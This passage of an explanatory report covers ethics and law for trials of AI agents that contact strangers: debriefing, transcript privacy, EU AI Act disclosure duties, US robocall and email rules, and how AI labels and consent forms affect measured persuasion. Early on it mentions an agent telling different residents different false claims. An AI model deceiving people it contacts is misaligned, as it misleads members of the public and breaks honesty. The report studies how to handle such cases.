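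The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires researchers who deceive people to tell them so as early as is feasible, and to let them withdraw their data. Wardle and colleagues note that most advice on debriefing was written for fixed material, such as a false news story that every participant read. An agent may make different false claims to different people, telling one resident that the trees are free and another that the mayor will be there. A single explanation sent to both would correct neither claim, so someone has to read the transcripts and write to each person who was misled.

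Debriefing people who never replied means sending them another message they didn't ask for. A link in the first email to a page about the trial would let curious people find out without bothering the rest. The same email should have a one-click way to stop all contact. With the ethics board's approval, the testers can delete the details of anyone who opts out but still count them anonymously in the total. Leaving them out would shrink the denominator most for the agent that annoyed the most people.

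The transcripts need protection too. People may reveal details about their health or politics in a conversation, and removing their names doesn't always hide who they are. Wardle and colleagues suggest giving researchers different levels of access. That would suit uninvolved people better than publishing every conversation by default, as the Village did with its emails.

### The duty to say that an agent is an AI

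The EU AI Act's *Article 50*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must make this clear by the first interaction at the latest, unless it is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, more than seven months after the Village's kindness emails. A grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

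The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they deal directly with agents. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission gives a label at the top of an email as an example, and considers a vague word such as "assistant" insufficient. The rules also cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, although unforeseeable use alone does not bring a company under them. If a US developer deliberately emails residents of Lyon, use in the EU is foreseeable.

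The rules exclude systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. A university that built an agent only for a trial might therefore be exempt, though it would still have to follow data protection law and ethical standards. A company trying out a future product on strangers probably would not be exempt, because the separate exclusion for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

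The guidelines don't require a label if a person properly reviews the AI's text, sends it and is the main one talking to the recipient. In a crossed trial, this could mean that the agent working alone has a label and the agent with a helper doesn't. The testers couldn't then separate the helper's effect from the label's, so they should label both.

### Calls, texts and email

US rules depend heavily on how the message arrives. On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls. Telemarketers therefore need prior written consent to use such a voice unless an exemption applies (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024). The rule still applies when a live person controls the voice. But the ruling doesn't require consent merely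 for using AI to write text (Squire Patton Boggs, *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA*, 2024).

Texts come under the rules on autodialers, which are machines that can store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that senders, including political campaigns and charities, generally need consent before using one to text a mobile phone. An agent that works through a fixed list of voters may not meet the definition, so the testers need legal advice about the software as well as the message.

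Anyone who replies "STOP" to an automated text must get no more of them. A stricter rule, which the FCC has delayed until 31 January 2027, would extend that request to all of a sender's automated calls and texts, even on unrelated subjects, according to Orrick's *FCC extends robocall consent revocation rule waiver to January 2027* (2026). A careful tester would follow it already, since someone who has told an agent to stop is unlikely to welcome a survey from the same number.

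US disclosure rules for AI callers are a separate matter. In 2024 the commission proposed requiring AI-generated calls to disclose that they use AI (Federal Register, 2024). In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed a bill that would require disclosure when an automated call uses AI to imitate a human.

The law restricts cold email less in the United States than in Europe. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a US company can send commercial email without consent but must offer a working way to opt out. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a company sends marketing email to an individual. A researcher's question may not count as marketing, but a person's name and email address are still personal data. Under EU data protection law, the sender needs a legal basis for using that data and must normally tell people where it came from.

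### What a label and a consent form change

Suppose that 2 per cent of people answer an unlabelled email, 1 per cent answer the same email with an AI label, and a conversation shifts opinion by 0.36 standard deviations in both cases. The label then halves the average effect over everyone contacted, from 0.0072 to 0.0036 standard deviations. An experiment that assigns people to conversations would not detect this drop, because it does not measure how many people choose to reply.

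Testers should compare everyone who received each version of the message, because comparing only the people who reply could mislead. People who answer a message labelled as coming from an AI are probably more comfortable with AI, and may be easier for it to persuade. The label could then appear to make the agent more convincing when it had only driven away the sceptics. The label also has to appear before people decide whether to answer. If the AI is revealed only in the third message, the trial measures how often people reply to an apparent human.

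Asking for consent changes who gets the agent's message. If the council asked 100,000 residents whether an AI may contact them, 5,000 agreed, and 1,500 of those replied to the agent, the reply rate would be 30 per cent among those who agreed and 1.5 per cent among everyone asked. Neither is the rate for cold outreach, since some residents who ignored the consent form might have answered the agent.

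Asking for consent also alerts people to the test, so a resident who signed a form last week may expect the email and guess its purpose. The testers could ask for permission to send several kinds of message over the next six months, so that fewer people connect the agent with the form. Those who agree would still be recruited strangers, but they would at least read the email at home, without being paid to finish it.

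This limit matters less for AI phone calls. A US business that has to get consent before using an artificial voice can't lawfully make such calls to people who would refuse, so it should be tested on people who agree. Their responses wouldn't reliably predict how the public would respond to a scammer using the same software, because the scammer would also call people who hadn't consented.
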